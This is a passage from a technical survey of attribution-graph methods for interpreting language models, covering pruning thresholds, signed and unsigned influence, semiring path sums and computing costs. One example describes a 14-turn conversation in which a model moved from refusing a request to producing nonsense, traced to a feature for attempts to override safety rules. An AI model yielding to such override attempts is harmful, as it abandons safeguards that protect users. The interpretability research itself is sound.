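Shorter paths are easier to read but may not be closer to what the model does. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of length seven made up only of Copenhagen features, each activating a similar one in a later layer. The cross-layer graph merges these into features in layer 1, which removes repetition and prevents a single missing feature from breaking the chain. However, the per-layer graph also shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph cannot show. If the original model also works this way, the cross-layer graph is less faithful in this respect, despite its better scores.

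More accurate features also do not always give higher scores. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* trained three kinds of sparse autoencoder on the language model Qwen2.5-7B, one with features for single tokens, one with features for whole turns of a conversation, and a nested one that learned both together. The nested autoencoder reproduced activations slightly less well than the token-level one, with an error of 0.167 against 0.162, but it had the highest replacement and completeness scores in tests on 300 conversations. Both scores also rose with conversation length. The reason is unclear, but longer conversations may spread the computation over more features.

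### How much pruning removes

With the default thresholds, Ameisen and colleagues typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The exact fractions depend on prompt length. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so they explore it in an interactive viewer and group similar features by hand.

To measure what pruning loses, they count pruned nodes as errors when computing completeness. They need to do this because the algorithm rescales the remaining inputs. If we removed R from the example and rescaled, feature A would get all its input from E, and the graph would appear to explain T perfectly.

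The table shows the results for one prompt, in which the model completes the acronym of an invented organisation.

| Node threshold | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

Pruning from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by only 0.04, or about 0.0004 per node removed. Pruning from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, or about 0.004 per node, ten times as much. The table has no sharp break that would make one threshold the natural choice.

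Other kinds of graph shrink less. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* applied the same thresholds to a 14-turn conversation in which a model went from refusing a request to producing repetitive nonsense. Pruning reduced the number of nodes from 7,239 to about 1,300 (a factor of about 6) and the number of edges from 10.4 million to about 110,000 (a factor of about 95). In *DifFRACT*, pruning reduced the number of nodes by a factor of about 2.4 and the number of edges by a factor of about 10. Its graphs were already much smaller before pruning because it merges all the positions at which a feature is active into one node. It also keeps every error node.

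### What the thresholds do not guarantee

Ameisen and colleagues chose their thresholds by hand to keep the important paths while making the graphs small enough to interpret, and they call the values arbitrary. The values have nevertheless become a convention. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* lists 0.8 and 0.98 as the library's defaults, along with a limit of 7,500 feature nodes, and *DifFRACT* uses the same two thresholds. Users can change the defaults, and an example by Hanna and colleagues sets the edge threshold to 0.95.

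Keeping 80% of the summed influence does not mean keeping 80% of the paths, even when we weight the paths by strength. The sum counts a walk once for every node it visits, but a path remains only if we keep all its nodes. Suppose we keep only E and feature B in the example, as the pseudocode would. These two nodes have 67% of the summed influence, but the only path left is E→B→T, which has a strength of 0.429, so 43% of walks stay within the pruned graph. Longer paths are more likely to be lost because they depend on more nodes.

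A node can have a high influence score because almost any answer to the prompt would depend on it, while the feature that determines the particular answer has a low score. A pruned graph that keeps 80% of the influence therefore does not necessarily explain 80% of the behaviour we are interested in.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives an example using sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it names the profession. Features for the word "accountant" were already active at this point. Only a small part of the flow from the inputs to the logits passed through these planning features, probably because most of the flow went through features that promote "a" and "an" alike. Yet setting the planning features to zero made the model less likely to correctly choose "an".

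A test of the opposite case comes from Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, who tried to change the answers of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Their prompts asked for the capital of the state containing a given city. For each pair of states, they suppressed features related to the first and amplified features related to the second, then checked whether the model named the second state's capital. They chose the features in three ways:

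- Features in groups labelled by concept, such as "Texas" or "Austin", changed the answer as intended in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs.
- Features chosen only for their high influence, with about the same total influence as the labelled groups, did so in 4.2%.
- Random features from the same layers did so in 0.7%.

The comparison somewhat favours the labelled groups, because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each pair and counted the best one. But in a smaller test with Austin as the intended answer, labelled features succeeded for 40 of 49 states, while the most influential features succeeded for at most 6, even with up to 2.9 times as much total influence.

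The same test shows that a graph's replacement and completeness scores are a poor measure of how well it identifies the features that control an answer. For the Dallas prompt, the automatic method placed 458 features in labelled groups, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A person had selected only 21 features for the same prompt, with a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. When Birardi and Paulo amplified the features the person had chosen, the answer changed for 38 of 49 states, almost as many as with the automatic groups.

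### Different thresholds and different features

The pruning thresholds are arbitrary, so a circuit found with one setting may look different with another. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) pruned a single attribution graph of Gemma-2-2B with three pairs of thresholds and measured the share of total influence each pruned graph retained.

| Node threshold | Edge threshold | Edges | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|---|
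| 0.6 | 0.95 | 625 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 25,478 | 0.93 |

Only 2.5% of the edges found in any of the three graphs appeared in all of them. On average, two graphs shared 13% of the edges found in either one. Parekh proposes treating the edges found in every graph as a reliable core and the others as uncertain.

However, these figures mostly reflect the sizes of the graphs. The core has 625 edges, as many as the smallest graph, so the other two graphs contain all of the smallest one. Two graphs of 625 and 25,478 edges cannot overlap by more than 625/25,478, or 0.025, even if the edges are ranked identically for both. If each graph contains all the smaller ones, the average overlap is 0.13, which is what Parekh found. Taking the edges common to all three therefore gave the same result as using the strictest thresholds.

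In a larger test with 25 combinations of thresholds from similar ranges, only 180 edges appeared in every graph, even though one combination was the pair that had produced 625 edges. The order of the edges must therefore depend somewhat on the thresholds, possibly because the algorithm rescales the weights after it deletes nodes. The 180 edges retained 0.72 of the influence.

Edges outside the core also carry substantial influence. In the test with three settings, the 625 core edges carried 47% of the influence of all the edges present. Another 6,214 edges, each found in only one or two of the graphs, carried 45%. A stricter threshold removes many weak edges whose combined influence is large.

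Parekh also compared the core with the 625 highest-scoring edges from the largest graph. The core retained 0.78 of the influence, and those edges retained 0.73. Since the core is the smallest pruned graph, this result supports pruning nodes before edges. Choosing edges by score alone can keep an edge but drop the ones that connect it to the input.

The choice of features can change a circuit more fundamentally than the thresholds, because it determines which nodes exist. Parekh names this choice as a second source of uncertainty but leaves testing it to future work. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* gives an example from the conversation that ended in repetitive nonsense. With features for whole turns, the procedure traced the nonsense to a feature for attempts to override safety rules, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers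 in earlier turns. With token-level features, which included none for such attempts, the same procedure led to features for chemical names and the JSON data format. The first explanation is easier to understand, but this comparison alone cannot show that it is correct.

### Separate thresholds for images and text

Ranking all nodes together can also remove an entire part of a model from the graph. In the two-stream image generators in *DifFRACT*, text features concentrate in the early layers and image features dominate the later ones. With one threshold for all nodes, a whole group of layers in one stream can fall below it even if those layers contribute to the result.

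*DifFRACT* therefore ranks the nodes of each stream separately and keeps those that account for 80% of that stream's influence. It then applies the 98% threshold separately to the edges that start in each stream. This guarantees that both streams remain visible, but the algorithm can keep a node in the less influential stream while deleting a higher-scoring node from the other.

Even with equal thresholds, the pruned graphs differ in size. The median pruned graph has 310 nodes when it explains an image feature (900 before pruning) and 493 when it explains a text feature (1,010 before pruning). According to *DifFRACT*, a few image features have most of the influence in their stream, so fewer features are needed to reach 80% than in the text stream, where influence is spread more evenly.

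*DifFRACT* also uses its conservation identity to measure the loss in terms of the original signed attributions. Pruning widened the average gap between the sum of a feature's incoming edges and the correct total from 7.9% to 12.4% for image features and from 5.1% to 9.1% for text features. In some graphs, pruning narrowed the gap because deleting attributions happened to offset an existing error.

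## Positive and negative paths, and other ways to combine paths

The influence score used for pruning treats a path that lowers the output the same as one that raises it. If we keep the signs, the path sum gives each source's contribution to the output. A feature can have a high influence score but a signed sum near zero, because its positive and negative paths can cancel.

### Signed shares

The signed share of a source s in a target t is its direct attribution divided by the target's signed total input:

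S(t, s) = D(t, s) / h(t), where h(t) = Σ over all nodes m of D(t, m).

The attributions are normalised like the weights used for pruning, except that they keep their signs. Each row still sums to 1, but its entries can be negative or larger than 1. The table gives the signed shares for the five-node example.

| Target | From E | From R | From A | From B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |
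| B | 1.667 | 0 | −0.667 | 0 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 |

To see what a product of signed shares means, take a path s→m→n→t. Let a(s) be the activation of s, and let w(m, s) be the linear weight from s to m, so that D(m, s) = a(s)·w(m, s). The product along the path is

[a(s)·w(m, s) / h(m)] · [a(m)·w(n, m) / h(n)] · [a(n)·w(t, n) / h(t)].

In a linear network without biases, each node's activation equals its total input. Then a(m) cancels h(m) and a(n) cancels h(n), which leaves

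a(s)·w(m, s)·w(n, m)·w(t, n) / h(t).

The numerator is the amount that reaches t from s along this path. Adding up the fractions for all paths therefore gives the exact share of the output that comes from s, and removing s lowers the output by that share.

If a node has a bias, we have to divide by its input including the bias. Suppose B has a bias of 0.5, which raises its activation to 3.5, its attribution to T to 7 and T itself to 11. Dividing by 3.5 gives E→B→T a share of (5/3.5) × (7/11) = 10/11, which is correct because this path contributes 10 of the 11 units. Dividing by 3, the input without the bias, would give 35/33, which is more than the whole output. The bias acts as one more source, with a share of 1/11.

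*DifFRACT* reports this kind of signed share of a target's input for features and error nodes, leaving out the bias.

### A feature with no net effect

Feature A has a direct share of 0.4 in T and an indirect share of −0.667 × 0.600 = −0.4 through B, so its total share is 0. The table compares the signed totals with the unsigned influence scores and gives the value of T after removing each node from the linear network.

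| Node | Signed total | Influence | T without the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.000 | 0.857 | 0 |
| B | 0.600 | 0.600 | 4 |
| A | 0 | 0.571 | 10 |
| R | 0 | 0.143 | 10 |

Without feature A, T loses the 4 units that A contributed directly. But B is no longer inhibited, so its activation rises from 3 to 5 and its contribution to T rises from 6 to 10, which leaves T at 10. The thresholds don't matter here because B remains active throughout.

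Influence therefore measures how much a node is involved in producing the output, but removing a node with a high score might not change the output. Feature A, for example, has a score of 0.571 but does not promote T.

Feature A has a net effect of zero on T because its two effects cancel. If we remove A but hold B at 3, T falls to 6. If we block only A's effect on B, T rises to 14. The two effects might not cancel on another prompt, for example one where B is inactive. If we ranked nodes by net effect to prune the graph, we would delete feature A and lose the explanation of why B is only 3.

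### Why pruning uses unsigned weights

Signed shares become very large when a node's inputs nearly cancel. Suppose feature A inhibited B more strongly, with an attribution of −4.9 instead of −2. B's total input would be 0.1, so E's share of it would be 50 and A's would be −49. B would contribute only 0.2 to T, and T would fall to 4.2. The unsigned shares of E and A in B would be only 0.505 and 0.495.

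The path sums are still correct despite these extreme values. E→B→T has a share of 50 × 0.048, or 2.38, because the small activation of B cancels. We can also sum the linear weights first and divide only once, by the final output, to avoid dividing by small numbers. The path sums become unstable only if that output is close to zero.

Signed totals cause a more basic problem for pruning, though. In the modified example, they are 1.345 for E, 0.048 for B, −1.381 for A and −0.345 for R, which add up to −0.333. Keeping the nodes that account for 80% of a negative number makes no sense. Signed shares are also not probabilities, so the random walk that explains the influence score doesn't apply to them.

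How much the choice matters in a real model depends on how much the positive and negative contributions cancel. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) measured the direct contributions of individual MLP units and attention channels to the logit of the predicted token, without using paths. In a 12-layer model with 46,080 such components, the negative contributions typically added up to 20 times the size of the net contribution. The number of components needed to reach 90% of the total depended almost entirely on which total was used.

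| Total | Components needed for 90% (median) |
|---|---|
| Net of positive and negative contributions | 53 |
| Positive contributions only | 11,974 |
| Absolute values | 23,971 |

Oskin argues that 53 is the right count and that most of the opposing contributions come from keeping the residual stream organised. The net ranking picks out components that matter specifically for the prediction. Removing its top 64 components lowered the target's logit by 5.5 times the average change in other logits. The ratio was 3.2 when the ranking used absolute values, which also selects components that oppose the prediction.

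If the negative contributions total 20 times the net, the positive ones, which support the prediction, must total about 21 times the net. The 53 components add up to 90% of the net, so they hold only about 4% of the positive contributions. When contributions are added from largest to smallest, the running total passes 90% of the net almost at once, climbs to about 21 times the net, and then falls back to the net.

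Oskin also looked for components that suppress a particular wrong answer, using pairs of passages that ended in the same four tokens but led to different confident predictions. In at least 95% of the pairs, the losing token still had a positive net contribution, but the other token received more. Removing the components that pushed the losing token down had no more effect than it would have for any other token. This suggests that much of the negative total does not come from a targeted mechanism. Some inhibition is clearly targeted, such as when features for familiar people in Claude 3.5 Haiku suppress features for being unable to answer.

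### Setting negative weights to zero

Ameisen and colleagues mention discarding negative weights as a simple alternative to taking absolute values. In the five-node example, this would delete the edge from A to B, so B would get all its input from E. Feature A would then have an influence of 0.4 and would appear only to support T. That number counts only paths on which every step is positive, so it measures neither A's net effect nor its full involvement. Discarding negative weights also removes some paths that raise the output. If one feature inhibits another that inhibits the output, the path has a positive strength, but both of its edges are deleted.

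Walker and Ewetz use this method in their graphs of tokens. They set negative attributions to zero, scale each token's incoming weights to sum to 1, and sum over paths with A(I − A)⁻¹, which equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I. They acknowledge that negative values can represent real inhibition, but object that passing them through the graph makes magnitudes unstable and causes signs to alternate and values to cancel.

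To test this, they relaxed the two conditions in turn on 100 questions that require several steps of reasoning, using the language model Qwen 3 8B. The table gives two scores, RISE and MAS, which are computed by perturbing the prompt to test an explanation (lower is better). The direct attributions came from either perturbing the text or combining attention with integrated gradients.

| Weights | Perturbation, RISE | Perturbation, MAS | Attention and gradients, RISE | Attention and gradients, MAS |
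|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attributions only, no paths | 0.241 | 0.360 | 0.364 | 0.464 |
| Non-negative, scaled to sum to 1 | 0.186 | 0.250 | 0.351 | 0.444 |
| Non-negative, not scaled | 0.212 | 0.325 | 0.346 | 0.441 |
| Signed, not scaled | 0.214 | 0.332 | 0.354 | 0.451 |

Walker and Ewetz conclude that both conditions are needed. However, the unscaled weights did slightly better than the scaled ones with attention and gradients. The last two rows differ only in whether negative values remain, and no score changes by more than 0.010. Scaling made the larger difference in the perturbation results. No version scaled the weights while keeping their signs, so the experiment does not test signed shares.

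Discarding negative contributions has a longer history in explanations of image classifiers. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) shows that several well-known methods, including guided backpropagation and the z⁺-rule, filter out negative terms on the way back through the network. The z-rule, the z⁺-rule's counterpart that keeps the signs, is equivalent to multiplying the input by the gradient. In a linear network, this product is the signed path sum before dividing by the output.

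The z⁺-rule gives each input its share of a neuron's positive contributions, which produces a non-negative matrix for each layer. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) found that the product of these matrices converges to a matrix of rank 1 over many layers, and in simulations it did so exponentially fast. All columns of a rank-1 matrix are multiples of each other, so starting from a different output changes the strength of the explanation but not its pattern. Attention rollout loses information in much the same way. The risk is probably smaller for attribution graphs, whose paths have only two to four steps on average.

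A method can also keep positive and negative influence in separate channels, as *A disease-contextualized atlas of proteome-scale molecular influences of natural products* (2026) does for a network of 16,899 proteins. A positive edge leaves a signal in its current channel, and a negative edge moves it to the other one. The weights of both kinds of edge are fractions of the same absolute total. In the five-node example, feature A would send 0.400 to T through the positive channel and 0.171 through the negative one. These add up to A's influence of 0.571 and show that A affects T both positively and negatively.

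However, the channels differ by 0.229, even though A's net effect is zero. Dividing by the absolute total makes the negative path too weak, because B's inputs have an absolute total of 7 but a signed total of 3. We can get the correct amounts by computing the path sum twice, once with signed shares and once with their absolute values. For feature A, the results are 0 and 0.8. The positive part is half their sum and the negative part is half their difference, so both are 0.4.

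### Cancellation before any path is counted

Opposite effects can also cancel while we build the graph. Suppose a feature contributes 5 to a target from one token position and −4 from another. If we merge the two positions into one node by adding the attributions, the edge has a weight of 1. Taking absolute values after merging still gives 1, but taking them before merging would give 9.

*DifFRACT* merges positions by adding their signed attributions, which reduces the number of nodes about 12-fold when the target is an image feature. It merges them only after building the whole graph, because a feature whose attributions cancel might otherwise never enter the graph. According to *DifFRACT*, cancellation did not seem to be the main limitation for the targets it studied. It also stores a map of each feature's activations across positions, but the map does not include attributions, so it cannot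 show that a feature helped the target at one position and hurt it at another.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes the same problem in methods that search for circuits automatically. The most important edge at one position can drop out of the circuit because scores with the opposite sign at other positions cancel its score. The paper proposes checking for this by ranking the edges twice, once by adding up absolute scores over all positions and examples, and once by adding up signed scores over positions before taking absolute values. Any difference between the rankings comes from cancellation across positions.

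The effect of cancellation can be small. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measured how similar edge scores were between groups of inputs in five models. The cosine similarity was 0.948–0.987 after summing signed scores over positions and 0.949–0.982 with the positions kept separate. Because of possible cancellation, the paper does not use these numbers to estimate how much of the difference between groups comes from the edges and how much from the positions.

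### The same recursion with other operations

A sum over paths is only one way to combine them. To see what else is possible, we can write the sum as a recursion. Let f(s) be the total strength of all paths from s to a fixed target t, with f(t) = 1. Working backwards from t, each earlier node gets

f(s) = Σ over all nodes m of A(m, s)·f(m).

This works because a·b + a·c = a·(b + c), so paths that begin with the same edge can share one multiplication by its weight. Any other pair of operations with this property, called distributivity, can replace addition and multiplication. For example, max(a·b, a·c) = a·max(b, c) if no number is negative, so the recursion can find the strongest path by using max instead of addition.

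A semiring is a set with two suitable operations, one replacing addition and the other replacing multiplication. Both must be associative, and the first must also be commutative. Each needs a neutral element, like 0 for addition and 1 for multiplication, and combining anything with the "0" under the second operation must give "0". The table shows some results for the paths from E to T in the five-node example.

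| In place of the sum | In place of the product | Edge weights | Meaning of the result | E to T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Product | Unsigned shares | Total influence | 0.857 |
| Maximum | Product | Unsigned shares | Strength of the strongest path | 0.429 |
| Sum | Product | 1 for every edge | Number of paths | 3 |
| Minimum | Sum | 1 for every edge | Steps in the shortest path | 2 |

Semirings are a standard tool in natural language processing. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Vieira, 2023) uses them as a general framework for algorithms that reuse partial results, and presents a system that automatically searches for faster versions of these algorithms.

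Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, applied the idea to neural networks. The nodes of their graph are individual numbers in the computation, and the edge weights are the derivatives of single operations. Ordinary backpropagation adds up the paths, which gives the gradient but not how much each path contributes to it. Earlier researchers had looked for the most important paths by listing them all, which they managed for 40,000 paths in a two-layer network, but they had to use an approximation for BERT. With a semiring, the time needed grows only in proportion to the number of edges.

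When computing the maximum path strength recursively, negative weights can reverse which path is largest. Suppose an edge of weight −1 leads to a node from which two paths continue to the target, with strengths 3 and −2. The full paths have strengths −3 and 2, so the maximum is 2, but a recursion that keeps only the larger value at each node would return −3. The recursion therefore has to keep both the largest and the smallest value at each node, or use absolute values, which Du and colleagues mention as a variant.

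They also computed the entropy of the paths, which measures how evenly the gradient spreads over them. If p is the absolute strength of a path and Z is the sum of these strengths, the entropy is

H = −Σ over all paths of (p/Z)·log(p/Z).

We can compute the entropy without listing the paths by assigning each edge of weight w the pair (|w|, −|w| log |w|). Pairs add component by component, and the product of (a, b) and (c, d) is (ac, ad + bc). Multiplying the pairs along a path gives (p, −p log p), where p is the product of the |w| along that path. Summing over all paths gives (Z, Q), and the entropy is Q/Z + log Z.

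In the five-node example with unsigned shares, the three paths from E to T carry 50%, 35% and 15% of the total influence. The entropy of these shares is 1.00 with natural logarithms, so the influence is as spread out as it would be across about 2.7 equally strong paths. Since the calculation uses absolute values, the result is the same whether the paths support each other or cancel.

### What the strongest paths showed

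Du and colleagues first tested the strongest path on a task where they knew which parts of the model should matter. They trained a one-layer transformer to detect, with perfect accuracy, whether the first number in a sequence of ten appeared again. The obvious solution is to compare the first token's query with the keys of the others. They then checked whether the strongest path from each token went through its query, key or value, or skipped the attention layer through the residual connection. As expected, the query was important for the first token, and the highest path value for any token came through the key of the repeated one.

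They then studied how a six-layer BERT model chooses between verb forms such as "has" and "have". They used 670 sentences that also contained a misleading noun, one that differed in number from the subject, such as "band" in "all the other albums produced by this band have their own article". For the subject, the strongest path mostly followed the residual connection until the last layer, where it went entirely through attention, with 76% of the gradient passing through the keys. The misleading nouns showed a similar but weaker pattern. Averaged over all tokens, the strongest path mainly followed the residual connection in every layer.

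Keys affect the output only by changing the attention pattern, so an attribution graph with fixed attention patterns would leave out the step that is most important for the subject according to these paths.

Du and colleagues' entropy experiment contradicted their hypothesis that models trained on harder tasks would spread the gradient over more paths. They trained two-layer transformers on a range of artificial tasks, such as checking whether a sequence contains certain numbers, and excluded models with an accuracy of 90% or less. They measured a task's difficulty by training the model repeatedly on growing amounts of data and adding up its loss. Among tasks with two possible answers, entropy seemed to fall as difficulty rose. In a family of counting tasks, it fell at first and then rose. They offer a tentative explanation but consider the relationship unclear, so a graph's entropy is not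 yet a useful measure of task difficulty.

The method was also slow. Computing all three quantities for a single sentence could take several minutes with the six-layer BERT. Du and colleagues had to write their own differentiation library, and they suggested building semirings into the major deep learning frameworks. They also suggested extending the method to find the k strongest paths.

### Later ways of combining paths

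*The Gradient of Algebraic Model Counting* (2025) cites Du and colleagues and gives a more general framework for computing derivatives in any semiring. The paper is part of research that combines logic with learning.

Some later studies of language models trace strong connections greedily instead. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning with the path-finding algorithm of Dunefsky and colleagues. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a model's weights into subcomponents and follows the strongest attribution back from one to the next. For "The princess lost her crown", one path carries information about the princess's gender to the next token, and another detects the verb "lost" and signals that a pronoun may follow. A separate, less strict pruning method left six subcomponents, almost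 exactly the ones with the strongest attributions on these two paths.

The greedy method, which follows the strongest edge at each step, does not always find the strongest path. Suppose an output gets 60% of its input from one node and 40% from another. If the first node has ten equal inputs, each path through it has strength 0.06. If the second node has only one input, the path through it has strength 0.4. The greedy method follows the 60% edge and misses the stronger path, which the recursion with the maximum would find.

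*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) returns to summing over all paths, but weights them by their length, as Katz did. It applies this to the tokens in the reasoning of models that process both images and text. If In(r) is the total strength of paths that reach token r from earlier tokens, and Out(r) is the total strength of paths from r to the tokens under study, the score of r is

(1 + In(r))·Out(r).

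Every path into r can continue along every path out of it, so In(r)·Out(r) counts the paths that pass through r. The added 1 accounts for the paths that begin at r. A token can therefore score highly because it passes on influence from earlier tokens, even if the paths that begin at it are no stronger than another token's.

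## What the computation costs when the nodes are features

Summing influence over an attribution graph requires finding the edges, storing them, and adding up the paths. Adding up the paths is usually the least demanding step. Finding the edges takes most of the computing time, and storing them limits how long the prompt can be.

### Finding the edges

One backward pass from a target gives the weights of all its incoming edges. Embeddings and error nodes have no incoming edges, so a full graph needs one pass for each active feature and each output logit. Ameisen and colleagues report that these passes account for most of the computation in building a graph. They evaluated their method on only 260 prompts because each graph took so much computation to generate.

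The number of passes grows with the length of the prompt, because every token activates its own features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku with a dictionary of 30 million features, of which 235 are active per token on average. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore has about 23,500 feature nodes and needs about as many passes. Each pass also covers more positions in a longer prompt, so the total computing time grows at least with the square of the length.

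Some earlier researchers set each active feature to zero and reran the model, which also takes one run per feature. Hanna and colleagues note that this takes a lot of computation even for small models. Each run measures how one feature affects the model's performance, whereas a backward pass gives the exact direct effect of every earlier node on its target.

In *DifFRACT*, a different step takes the most time. After each backward pass, the algorithm multiplies the result by the decoder vectors of all 49,152 features in each transcoder, then discards the products for inactive features. On average, at most 1.2% of a transcoder's features are active at a position. Skipping the inactive features would reduce the multiplications in this step at least 80-fold, though GPUs are less efficient at such irregular calculations.

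### Storing the edges

The adjacency matrix has an entry for every pair of nodes, so the matrix for a prompt ten times longer has a hundred times as many entries. The table assumes 235 active features per token and leaves out all other nodes. Inverting a general matrix with n rows takes about 2n³ additions and multiplications.

| Prompt length | Feature nodes | Matrix entries | Memory at 4 bytes each | Operations to invert |
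|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 2,350 | 5.5 × 10⁶ | 22 MB | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 100 tokens | 23,500 | 5.5 × 10⁸ | 2.2 GB | 2.6 × 10¹³ |
| 1,000 tokens | 235,000 | 5.5 × 10¹⁰ | 220 GB | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ |

Memory is a tighter limit than computing time. Estimates by Ameisen and colleagues imply that an H100, a GPU used in data centres, can perform about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second when training transcoders. At that speed, inverting the matrix would take a twentieth of a second for 100 tokens and less than a minute for 1,000. Real inversions are slower because they need higher numerical precision. But the matrix for 1,000 tokens would not fit in the 80 GB of memory that an H100 typically has.

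The backward passes take far more operations than the inversion. For a model with 2 billion parameters, an ordinary backward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 4 × 10¹¹ for 100 tokens. The passes used here stop at the MLPs, which saves much of this work. Even if each took a tenth as many operations as an ordinary pass, 23,500 of them would take about 36 times as many operations as inverting the matrix.

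Most entries of the matrix are zero because an edge can only lead to a later layer, and only to the same or a later token position. If the features are spread evenly over layers and positions, each condition rules out about half the pairs. That leaves a quarter of the entries, or about 1.4 × 10⁸ possible edges for 100 tokens. A program that stores only these edges must also record where each one belongs in the matrix, so it saves about half the memory instead of three quarters.

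Using fewer nodes also saves memory. For example, nodes can represent features of a whole conversation turn instead of a single token. According to Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online publication for interpretability research, these features come from averaging the residual stream over all tokens in a turn. With 235 active features per token, a 200-token turn has 47,000 feature nodes. If 235 features were active for the whole turn, it would have only 235 nodes, but we would lose any detail about individual words.

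### Why each prompt has its own graph

Summing the paths once for the entire dictionary, instead of again for every prompt, is impractical because it would take too much storage. The dictionary's 30 million features form 9 × 10¹⁴ pairs, and storing one weight for each pair would take 3.6 million GB.

Such a sum would also be hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues examined the weights that connect features through the residual stream alone, which are the same for every prompt. They sampled 1,000 features from their 18-layer research model and checked which pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among the largest positive weights, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. The model may never use these connections, but a sum over the whole dictionary would include every path through them.

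Most edges made sense once the features were limited to those active on addition problems. In the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features, which form 8.6 million pairs. A graph for a single prompt is limited further, to the features active on that prompt.

### Four ways to add up the paths

Listing every path is impractical even at a single token position. If the position's 235 active features are spread evenly over 20 layers, a path can go through any one of about 12 features in each layer or skip the layer, so there are about 10²² paths from the embedding to the output.

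Full inversion computes (I − A)⁻¹ − I, which contains the influence of every node on every other node. Listing the nodes in order of computation makes the matrix triangular, and an inversion that takes advantage of this needs only about a sixth of the usual operations.

Repeated vector–matrix products find the influence of every node on the output without inverting a matrix. The calculation starts with a row vector w that holds the probabilities of the output logits and zeros for all other nodes. Multiplying w by A gives the influence through one-step paths, multiplying the result by A gives the influence through two-step paths, and so on. The vector becomes zero once the number of steps exceeds the length of the longest path. The table shows this for the five-node example, using the unsigned shares from the section on pruning.

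| Node | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| A | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.57 |
| E | 0 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| R | 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

Back-substitution gets the same result by finishing one node before moving to the next. It uses the recursion from the previous section, but starts each logit with its probability instead of 1. It goes through the nodes in reverse order of computation, so the values of a node's targets are final before it reaches that node.

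In the five-node example, back-substitution uses each of the six edges once. Repeated products need eight multiplications, even if they skip all the zeros, because they use the two edges into feature A once for the path A→T and again for A→B→T. In a deep graph, repeated products may use an edge once for every possible path length from its target to the output.

The next table compares the four procedures for a prompt of 100 tokens. It assumes 1.4 × 10⁸ edges, a longest path of 20 steps, and repeated products that use the full matrix, including its zeros.

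| Procedure | What it gives | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Listing paths | The strength of each path | More than 10²² |
| Full inversion | Influence between all pairs of nodes | 2.6 × 10¹³ |
| Repeated vector–matrix products | Influence of every node on the output | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Back-substitution | Influence of every node on the output | 2.8 × 10⁸ |

The difference in running time between the last two is smaller than one would expect from the table, because GPUs compute large matrix products much more efficiently than they process nodes one at a time. A program can also do back-substitution one layer at a time, because features in the same layer have no edges between them.

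### Reverse-mode differentiation

Back-substitution is the same calculation as reverse-mode automatic differentiation, the general method behind backpropagation. This method starts at the network's output and works backwards, finding the derivative of the output with respect to each intermediate value. For each value, it takes the later values that use that value directly, multiplies their derivatives by the weights of the connecting edges, and adds the results. Edelman and colleagues refer to this equivalence in the title of their paper, *Backpropagation through Back Substitution with a Backslash*.

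Signed path sums don't require computing the edges. The backward passes that find the edges stop at the MLPs. If a pass instead continues through the transcoders, with the set of active features held fixed, it also sums the paths through all intermediate features. A single pass from a logit then gives the total signed effect of every feature on that logit.

The same shortcut does not work for influence. Each edge combines many routes through attention heads and the residual stream, and some of these can have opposite signs. We have to add up all of an edge's routes before taking its absolute value, so we need the value of each edge individually. We therefore need the thousands of passes both to see the edges and to use unsigned shares.

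### One output or all pairs

Pruning ranks nodes by their influence on the output, so it needs only one number per node. This remains true with several logits, because w combines them before the calculation starts. Edge scores require no further path sums, because each score is the edge's share multiplied by the influence of its target node.

Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode computes the full inverse and then reduces it to a single vector. For 23,500 nodes, this takes about 90,000 times as many operations as back-substitution. The full inverse is useful for other questions, such as how strongly each feature influences every other feature.

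A program could rank the nodes without storing the edges. It would process the targets from the last layer to the first. For each target, it would run the backward pass, convert the attributions to shares, add their contributions to the influence of the sources, and delete the shares. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the influence values would take up about 1 MB, compared with 220 GB for the matrix. The program would then have to repeat the backward passes for the nodes that remain after pruning, typically about a tenth of the total with the default thresholds.

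### Expanding the most influential nodes first

When pruning will delete most of the nodes, computing every node's incoming edges is wasteful, so Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build the graph greedily. They start with the output logits, estimate which of the nodes found so far have the most influence, and run backward passes only for those. This reveals new nodes and improves the estimates, so they repeat it until they have expanded a chosen number of nodes. Features that they find but do not expand count as errors, because the graph does not explain what activated them.

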